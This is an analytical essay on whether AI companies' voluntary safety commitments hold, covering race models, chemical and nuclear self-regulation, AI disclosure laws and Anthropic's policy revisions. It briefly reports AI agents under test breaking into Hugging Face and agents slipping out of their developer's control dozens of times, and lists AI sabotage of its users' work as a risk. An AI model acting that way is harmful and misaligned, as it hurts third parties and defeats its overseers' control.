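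In the middle range, both companies can keep pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other breaks away. The threat works only if each can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival cannot see it. A longer delay gives a company that breaks away a bigger lead before its rival responds, and beyond a certain length pacing no longer holds. If the danger is high enough, pacing can survive any delay, but both companies may still race.

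Secrecy makes the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model safer, but it endangers the companies in this model. This model seems to describe AI companies better, since they release new AI systems every few months and study each other's closely. Armstrong and colleagues' result is still a useful warning about publishing capabilities when companies have no agreement and no way to respond to a rival that speeds up.

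Cooperation also depends on what the companies stand to gain and lose. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote it, treat careful development as a collective action problem. Every company would prefer a world where all of them are careful to one where none are, but each may expect to do better by cutting corners. In their framework, a company should be careful if

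pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Here p is the company's estimate of the chance that its rival will be careful. The letters a to d are the company's payoffs when both are careful (a), when it is careful and its rival is not (b), when it cuts corners and its rival does not (c), and when both cut corners (d). Askell and colleagues draw five conditions from this that favour cooperation:

- **High trust:** each company thinks the other is likely to be careful (a higher p).
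- **Shared upside:** both gain a lot when both are careful (a higher a).
- **Low exposure:** a careful company loses little if its rival cuts corners (a higher b).
- **Low advantage:** a company gains little by cutting corners while its rival is careful (a lower c).
- **Shared downside:** both suffer badly if both cut corners (a lower d).

As a made-up example, suppose a = 3, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 1. Cutting corners is then the better choice whatever the rival does. If fines and lost customers reduce c to 2, being careful is better as long as the company thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to be careful too. If something also raises b to 0.5, that threshold falls to about 33 percent.

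A conditional commitment binds a company only if its rivals accept or meet the same standard. This lowers the risk of making a promise, because the company does not have to keep it while a rival overtakes it. A unilateral commitment, which a company keeps whatever its rivals do, leaves it fully exposed to that risk. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to human-level AI first, and to help it instead. This promise addressed the same risk for OpenAI's rivals, since a rival that believed it would have less to fear from being careful.

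Askell and colleagues think cooperation is harder when the leading companies are close together, since each has more to gain by cutting corners. This agrees with the lead-divided-by-enmity result. They also note that trust can build on itself or unravel, since a company has more reason to keep its promises when its rivals show they are keeping theirs, and less when its rivals break them.

### How much the prize matters

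In Gan's model of three racing companies, the condition that matters most is a low advantage from arriving first. Under a common rule covering the whole industry, one more month's delay would be justified if it lowered the total hazard by 0.0025. A racing company would accept the delay only if it lowered the hazard by about 0.083, which is 33 times as much. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.0025 of that, and the company's disregard for the losses its speed could inflict on its rivals accounts for 0.005. The remaining 0.075 comes from the hope of winning the market by arriving first.

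If arriving early mattered half as much to winning, the race would take 29 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent. Removing one of the three companies would have a similar effect, lengthening the race to about 28 months and lowering the chance of catastrophe to 53 percent. Adding a fourth company to the original three would shorten the race to under 15 months and raise the chance to 81 percent. Like Gan's other figures, these are better evidence of each effect's direction than of its size.

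In Gan's model, one company's restraint can also lead its rivals to slow down, because the restrained company is less of a threat, or to speed up, because the prize is easier to win. With three companies, slight restraint by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times the business that each company would keep without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. The companies also raced harder when they all spent five times as much on safety. The share of their computing power going to capability research rose from 50 to 75 percent, which offset part of the safety benefit.

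### Promises with penalties

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model what happens when companies can punish each other for breaking a promise. Two companies develop AI over about 100 rounds. They can take precautions, which cost money, or skip them and move faster (1.5 times as fast in the main example). The first to finish wins a prize far larger than anything earned along the way, and if they tie, they share it. A company that skipped precautions may then have an accident that wipes out everything it has gained.

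Two careless companies finish 1.5 times as fast as two careful ones, so both are better off careless when the risk of an accident is below about 33 percent. Above about 78 percent, carelessness is so dangerous that companies learn to avoid it without any rules. Between about 33 and 78 percent, both would be better off careful, but carelessness spreads because a careless company beats a careful one to the prize.

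Han and colleagues then let companies offer to commit to precautions before the race. The commitment takes effect only if both agree. A company can refuse and race without penalty, but if it signs and then cheats, its partner can slow it down, though this also slows the partner. In another version, an outside institution punishes the cheater.

The researchers simulated a population of 100 companies that tended to copy whichever strategy was doing best. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful companies were those that signed, kept their word and punished cheats. They did well partly because they abandoned caution and raced any rival that refused to sign, so refusing gave the rival no advantage. Han and colleagues found similar results when an institution did the punishing. But when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher just as much as the cheat, some companies began to sign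 promises and break them.

Compared with punishing every company that skips precautions, the voluntary system reduced carelessness in much of the middle range and left companies free to take risks when the danger was low. Han and colleagues count this freedom as a benefit, because careless companies in their model lose only their own gains. A real AI disaster could also hurt people who had no stake in the race, and an accident risk of 30 percent would then be far too high to tolerate.

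A company's safety policy usually lacks both features that make promises work in this model. Rivals do not have to sign it before it takes effect, and they have no obvious way to slow the company down if it cheats. Han and colleagues suggest that companies could damage a cheating company's reputation or enforce agreements through contracts.

### Where the models may mislead

Askell and colleagues point out that in ordinary markets, customers who can tell a safe product from a dangerous one will pay more for the safe one, so a company may gain from precautions that its rivals skip. Armstrong and colleagues leave out this benefit, because they assume that precautions only slow a team down until the race is over. Including it weakens the case that competition undoes every promise. But customers find it hard to judge the safety of an AI model, and they mostly care about dangers to themselves.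 A bank will pay for a model that does not invent figures, but it gains much less from a filter that stops strangers asking the model about pathogens. Customers therefore give companies the least reason to keep their promises about preventing catastrophes.

Askell and colleagues suggest that AI development may also be a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead instead of reaching a final goal. Coming second in such a race is less damaging and can even be an advantage, because latecomers can build on the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait to see what regulators do. A long race also gives companies time to earn each other's trust and to retaliate against cheats. However, if AI progressed fast enough, a company might gain a decisive lead before anyone could respond, which would make the race more like the single choice in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

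The model also leaves out the extra penalty a company faces for causing an accident, which is another reason for caution. In the model, every team suffers equally from a disaster, whoever causes it. In reality, a company whose product does serious harm can lose customers, face lawsuits and bring regulation on itself. Askell and colleagues think these pressures are the most likely reason drug companies do not race each other to the bottom on safety, even though being first to market is valuable to them. AI companies face weaker versions of the same pressures. A lawsuit also cannot take more from a company than it has, so the threat of one may do little to prevent a catastrophe that costs far more than the company is worth.

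Experimental evidence suggests that the threat of private losses may not be enough to prevent unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) sets out the rules of the race game that Domingos and Han used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Safe development moves a player forward by 1 per round and unsafe development by 1.5. The game lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Each unsafe choice raises the player's own risk of losing all their earnings, including the prize. Players who had fallen behind still chose unsafe development more often. Players also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round, so both carelessness and trust can spread in a long race.

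Several of the newer models also leave out the main promise of many safety policies, which is to do more safety work. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety knowledge advances at the same speed whatever the companies do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between two identical players such as the United States and China, makes the same assumption and names it as a limitation. In Gan's model, companies do safety research but cannot choose how much. Supporters of the race to the top expect a company's promise to help by leading it to discover cheap safeguards that everyone can use, but none of these models includes that benefit.

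Finally, most of these models assume that companies care only about their own payoffs. Askell and colleagues treat profit as companies' only motive in order to study something close to the worst case, but they say they do not find this assumption plausible. Many people who run or work at AI companies care about how their products affect the world. Askell and colleagues also warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling. A company that expects its rivals to abandon their promises has less reason to keep its own.

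## The case that promises last only with outside enforcement

In Han and colleagues' model, promises held when somebody could punish a company for breaking them. Many people who study regulation draw the same lesson from older industries. They think a voluntary promise changes what a company does only if outsiders can check whether the company keeps it and penalize a breach. Otherwise, they expect the company to publish a policy and file reports but operate much as before.

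King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, explain that companies with poor records may join a voluntary program so they can hide among better ones, and that any member may skip the parts that cost money. If the public cannot tell the members apart, a careless company gets the same reputation as a careful one while spending less. They suggest that penalties may have to come from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the result.

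People who hold this view disagree about who should enforce the promises. Some favour an industry body that inspects its members and can punish them. An essay in Lawfare proposes copying FINRA, through which American brokerage firms govern themselves under rules the government must approve. AI already has an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, which every major developer except xAI has joined, but it has no legal authority and no government oversees it. Others favour liability, under which courts make a company pay for harming or misleading people. Lawmakers have mostly chosen instead to make each company publish a safety policy and follow it.

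### Responsible Care, a promise without penalties

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent by 1990. People blamed the whole industry, so no company could repair its reputation alone. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, launched a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

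The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, from preventing pollution to planning for emergencies. The codes set out what companies should work on but let them decide how much to achieve. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it could set its own target and might comply by using less office paper. Each year the company graded its own progress and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but when King and Lenox wrote it had expelled nobody. One of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors can impose on each other.

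King and Lenox could test the programme because the US government already required factories to report their toxic emissions. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They also compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry, so that a company would not look dirty merely because it was large.

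The companies that joined tended to be bigger and better known than the rest, and they polluted more than similar companies. After joining, they cleaned up no faster than non-members, and in some analyses they were slower. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, but this method can estimate the effect of membership only from the few companies that joined or left during the period.

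The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so members could truthfully point to large reductions. But only non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it, in which case it did some good without speeding up its own members' improvement.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Their estimate adjusted for companies choosing whether to join, since a company that expected trouble over its pollution might have joined for protection. Plants in their sample were cutting pollution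 by about 4 percent a year at the time.

The programme seems to have done better on accidents, with estimates of its effect over the same years ranging from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents a year for every 100 plants. One plausible reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Sharing good practice may be enough when every member gains by adopting it. If so, the AI promises that most need enforcement would be those that protect people other than the company's staff and customers.

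From 2005, Responsible Care required members to get certification from outside auditors. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that the requirement had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants. Neither result rules out a small improvement, but both weaken the case that inspection alone will make promises hold.

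The codes may explain the failure. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing waste and follows it, but if the codes set no limit on waste, a heavy polluter can still pass. Similarly, an AI company with a weak safety policy could pass an audit that checks only whether it followed that policy.

### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Membership is voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs. INPO describes its methods in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which it helped the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to write.

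INPO inspects each plant about every two years. The largest reviews have traditionally involved 18 to 25 experts, who watch crews respond to simulated emergencies and examine maintenance, training and the behaviour of managers. The plant receives a grade from 1 to 5, and the team reports its findings to the utility's chief executive. If the utility does not fix a serious problem, INPO can take the matter to its board of directors and eventually suspend its membership. INPO has about 375 staff, many of them on loan from the industry, and spends about $110 million a year.

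A bad grade matters because a plant's insurer and the rest of the industry may learn of it. INPO sends its reports to the operators' collective insurer, which looks for problems that could affect a plant's insurability. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, said that insurance rates and pressure from the rest of the industry help hold a plant to account.

The Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, also gives utilities a financial stake in each other's safety. According to Reddy's essay on AI insurance, every operator must buy as much private insurance as it can get, and must help pay if a major accident at any plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers, even if its own safety record is spotless.

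The NRC can shut a reactor down. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". INPO normally keeps its findings confidential, but King and Lenox report that it twice showed an assessment to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

INPO's results look good. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the country has had no nuclear accident since Three Mile Island. It also cites a 1998 MIT analysis that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This evidence is weaker than that from the chemical studies because every utility joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its own rules after 1979, which probably explains some of the improvement.

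INPO still seems to add something the regulator could not easily supply. NRC chair Ho Nieh told Camacho's publication that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) argue in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* that industry groups have been key to safety in aviation and nuclear power, and that similar groups could put AI companies' expertise to use. But King, writing in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, thinks effective programmes need an outside threat, from campaigners or the government, as well as impartial checks on their members.

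### How AI compares with older industries

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies in the 1990s | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 26 utilities around 2011 | About 1,500, of which 160 had joined by 1996 | At least 13 with published safety policies |
| Competition between them | Limited when INPO began | Strong | Strong |
| Regulator that can halt the activity | Yes | Not for breaking the industry's codes | In the EU, but there is no equivalent in the US |
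| Insurer that sees inspection reports | Yes | No | No |
| Regular public data on harm or risk | Yes | Yes, on toxic emissions | Very little |

AI shares some of the conditions that helped INPO. The companies are few, they know more about their technology than any government does, and a disaster at one could bring strict rules on all of them. The US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill made the same point about drilling when it recommended something like INPO for oil companies. It wrote that an industry's reputation may "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members", as quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*.

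The commission also pointed out that nuclear and oil companies cannot operate without the government's permission. An American AI company needs no licence to train or release a model, so an industry body has no regulator to turn to when a member ignores it. Developers don't share insurance costs either, and a disaster at one company might even send customers to its competitors.

Companies also find it harder to be candid when they compete. In INPO's early decades, government regulation protected utilities from much competition, so a plant manager lost little by telling other utilities what had gone wrong. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a frank account of a safety problem may help a rival's engineers or sales staff.

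Measurement may be the hardest condition to meet. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, because few industries have to report as much as chemical companies do. In AI, nobody publishes a yearly figure for how close each model came to helping someone build a weapon.

The arrival of new reactor companies is testing INPO's approach. Only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors has joined INPO's programme for suppliers. A nuclear consultant told Camacho that newcomers have not seen the benefits and are more likely to regard INPO as red tape. An adviser to one newcomer, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. AI developers are more like these start-ups than like the utilities of 1979, which had just seen an accident threaten their whole business.

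### Laws that make companies follow their own policies

When AI's risks were still hard to specify, Anthropic's leaders thought detailed rules would probably miss the real dangers. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that the company therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. It backed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Europe went further by placing safety duties on the developers of the most capable models.

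California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework.

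New York Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Like that law, the act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially, reduce serious risks, secure them against attack and report serious incidents. The EU kept these duties when it simplified its rules in 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). The EU's code of practice is one way for companies to show that they comply. A company that signs the code's safety chapter writes a framework, follows it, and sends it to the EU's AI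 Office with a report on each model. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties.

| | Must publish | Must follow | Maximum penalty | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Its safety framework, changes to it, and a report on each new frontier model | Its own framework | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026, but the state's suit against OpenAI brings its claims under older laws |
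| New York's RAISE Act | Its safety framework | Its own framework | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None yet, since the law takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Summaries of its framework and model reports, if needed to assess or reduce risks | The Act's duties and, for signatories, their framework | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |

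For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum would be $300 million, 300 times California's penalty for a single violation. A developer expecting to earn billions from a new model could treat California's fine as a cost of doing business, unless it also feared bad publicity or fines for many violations.

The American laws deal better with a company that plainly breaks its promise than with one that rewrites the promise or words it vaguely. SB 53 makes it illegal to weaken a framework secretly, but a company can still weaken it openly if it gives its reasons. The law may even discourage ambitious promises, because a company's lawyers now have reason to remove any it might fail to keep. Anthropic's decision to keep its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the framework it uses to comply with the law is consistent with this concern, although the company may have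 had other reasons.

European officials can object that a developer's framework is inadequate, because the AI Act requires the developer to assess and reduce serious risks whatever its framework says. American reformers want something similar. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the federal government set binding standards for each developer's framework, base them on the best practice in the industry, and update them regularly.

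Amodei now also thinks disclosure isn't enough. He wants mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models for four kinds of risk, and he wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026.

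### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an attack by its AI agents. That July, about 700 agents being tested on their hacking skills had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days. The state called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

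California's case against OpenAI tests whether a state can hold a developer liable without a law written for AI. Bonta argues in part that OpenAI's safety promises misled the public, in breach of California's Unfair Competition Law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If the court agrees with Bonta, a voluntary promise could become enforceable as soon as a company advertises it.

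Bonta also argues that developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards is a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that interferes with rights the public shares. This claim could cover more conduct than a deception claim, because it does not depend on what OpenAI promised. A law against deception, on its own, gives companies a reason to promise less.

OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A spokesperson quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) said the company had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

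The state is asking for $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation of the competition law. The total depends on how the court counts violations. If each of the 80 incidents were one violation by each entity, the total would be $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted the people a company misled instead, and a million of them would bring the total to $5 billion. Bonta also wants a court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how the company works. Those orders could matter more than the fines, since a judge could enforce them for years.

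Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later. If the complaint is accurate, investigators with legal powers learned of dozens of incidents that OpenAI had not made public. But the case shows the limits of liability, because the state acted after the attack and a court may take years to decide whether OpenAI did anything unlawful.

### Objections to enforcement

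Critics of regulation worry that rules written too early will lock in weak or misguided standards. A company that meets the legal minimum may see no reason to do more, and officials may keep requiring a test long after it stops being informative. Laws like SB 53 avoid some of these problems by letting each company write and update its own framework, but the chemical industry's codes suggest that this flexibility is also their main weakness. Standards that the government revises regularly, as ARI proposes, would be a reasonable compromise if officials could keep up with the technology. Amodei warns that current policy efforts are at least a year behind.

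Enforcement may also burden small companies and protect large ones. The research organisation RAND warns that overly strict security requirements could limit innovation and create barriers for small firms. Established companies could also shape the rules around practices they already follow. King and Lenox want outsiders to impose the penalties partly because companies might otherwise use them against competitors.

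The objection is weak against the American disclosure laws. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million, and writing a framework costs very little compared with training a frontier model. The objection is stronger against mandatory testing before release, because a delay could ruin a start-up with one product but only inconvenience a company with several. A revenue threshold would protect such a start-up, but it could also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

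Some critics would rather regulate how people use AI than how companies build it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that rules on use can be just as onerous and are often more so. Such rules also move the burden from developers to the many businesses that use AI, most of which are much smaller.

People who want stronger laws complain that companies use voluntary promises to delay legislation. The Chemical Manufacturers Association began as a way to protect its members from harmful regulation, and Responsible Care gave it a programme it could cite. Something similar may be happening in nuclear power. Nieh has defended a plan to reduce the NRC's inspections partly by arguing that the industry's own safety culture is very strong. If the NRC reduces its oversight because INPO works well, it may weaken one of the threats that made INPO effective.

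The White House presented the 2023 AI commitments as a bridge to government action, but more than three years later Congress has not passed a law to replace them. The commitments did not necessarily cause the delay, since Congress is slow on most subjects and many members worry about falling behind China. The promises have also given lawmakers working practices to write into law, as in California.

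A company's response to a proposed binding law is a better guide to its motives than its voluntary promise. A company gives up little by supporting a law that requires only what it already does, and the law may inconvenience its rivals. Anthropic's support for SB 53 was partly of this kind, since it had been publishing a safety policy for two years. Amodei's call for a government power to block releases is more convincing, because officials could use that power against Anthropic.

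## What companies did when their commitments became costly

By 2026, AI models were capable enough to test promises that companies had made when the dangers were mostly hypothetical. Anthropic had promised to pause but withdrew the promise before it ever had to keep it. OpenAI interrupted the training of its best models. Several companies published safety documents late or not at all.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

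Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs) that required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place before a model needed them. The company described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels mostly undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

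ASL-3 proved practical to meet, but the levels above it did not seem to be. According to Karnofsky, people generally took them to require protection against hackers working for governments. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protections in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting it so tightly that it amounted to a pause. Anthropic pointed out that RAND considers its own highest security standard "currently not possible".

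Anthropic might also have had to pause on weak evidence. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available.

Anthropic revised the policy three times before it dropped the promise, and four times afterwards.

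| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promises a pause if safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Keeps that promise, but replaces fixed tests with a general argument that a model is far enough from a threshold, and allows six months between rounds of testing instead of three |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds thresholds for weapons and AI research, and drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
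| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrows the range of insiders that ASL-3 security has to stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause, and adds risk reports and a list of safety goals |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
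| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Rewrites the AI research threshold, lets Anthropic show fully unredacted risk reports to fewer staff, and requires it to disclose when it has redacted the public version |

Anthropic made the May 2025 change eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected with ASL-3 safeguards. The old text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a government, while the new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a government had compromised. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it just as the stricter requirement was about to apply.

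### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the measures the company plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for every frontier developer.

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends to all developers |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps people with basic training make known kinds of biological or chemical weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
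| AI helps expert teams make new and far worse weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers on specific threats | Make the same case for well-funded groups, probably with security that could stop most government hackers |
| AI systems with wide access sabotage the work of the people relying on them | Describe the systems, the monitoring and the risk in its reports | Make a strong case that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely |
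| AI automates or greatly speeds up research, including AI research | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the findings | Make a strong case that no user, employee or AI system will cause a catastrophe, even if the user has a government's backing |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation for known weapons, but it says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced" when the AI can automate research. It therefore kept the commitments it could already meet and turned the most demanding ones into recommendations.

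Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with a promise to publish more information. It will publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks. It must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and admit when a risk is high even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The policy requires outside review only for the most capable models, and only if the public version of the report leaves out important information, although METR has already reviewed a report. Anthropic has kept publishing the reports, most recently its August *Risk Report* (2026).

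Anthropic also publishes the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it says are not hard commitments. Karnofsky thinks ambitious but achievable goals motivate a company better than standards nobody knows how to meet. The early results fit that view. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched its planned security research projects. In October it finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months ahead of schedule, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). But Anthropic set these goals itself and judged whether it had met them, and neither goal required it to delay a product.

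In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic still promises to delay its models in two situations. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that reach the AI research threshold.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead:** if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
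- **All its competitors are careful:** if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic has not promised to delay in the situation it fears most, when a careless rival is close behind or ahead. Karnofsky describes the appendix as a signal of intentions, not a solution to the coordination problem. He opposes a stricter version because a company can seldom tell how safe its rivals' models are, and might commit itself to an expensive delay that helps nobody.

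Anthropic has since changed when these promises would apply by redefining the AI research threshold. In version 3.0, a model reached the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold is met if either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further. Doubling is a demanding standard because if computing power and better methods together normally make training nine times as effective each year, they would have to make it about 81 times as effective.

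Steady or slowing progress would not count under the second test, even if Anthropic estimated that progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an accelerating pace. That makes sense, but AI could do a large share of the company's research without triggering either promise to delay.

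The new weapons threshold is stricter in that it covers weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19, while the old one covered only far more destructive weapons. But it is also looser, because the model must now be able to substitute for one of a few hundred leading specialists, whereas before it only had to help an expert team significantly.

### Whether the old promise was binding

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* in February 2026 that the company wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models. He saw little sense in unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky says he never thought such commitments were a good idea, and wishes the first policy had not given such a strong impression of making them. He points out that METR's original proposal suggested an escape clause for companies whose rivals rushed forward. A company that used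 the clause was supposed to tell its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe.

Karnofsky also thinks a lone pause could backfire. He expected that, in the political climate of early 2026, a pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He says some companies close to the frontier would treat it as an opportunity.

Critics remember the promise differently. One recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus was bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Others say that people chose jobs partly because they believed this. The critics argue that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. An Anthropic researcher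 had once insisted that the policy made the conditions for a pause very clear. The researcher says this was a claim about the text, not a prediction that the text would never change.

Williams and Freund's comparison of the versions supports part of each side's account. The 2023 policy had an escape clause, but only for an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. Ordinary competition would not have qualified. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause in a footnote, allowing itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Karnofsky is therefore right that the promise was already conditional when Anthropic dropped it, but the critics are also right that the original was much firmer and that Anthropic did not correct people who thought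 it was still binding.

Anthropic's main change in 2026 was to promise weaker future safeguards by default, which it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. It had previously promised strong ones, which it could weaken if rivals did not match them. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they think it was better for the company to admit it would not than to leave the promise in place. But they still see a loss, because a pause would have been a credible warning to the public and might have pushed governments to act. They think a risk report in which Anthropic calls the danger unacceptable and releases the model anyway would not get the same reaction. Under the old clause, Anthropic had also said that if it lowered its safeguards because of a rival, it would invest significantly in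 making the case for regulation to the US government.

### OpenAI's competitor clause and its promise of computing power

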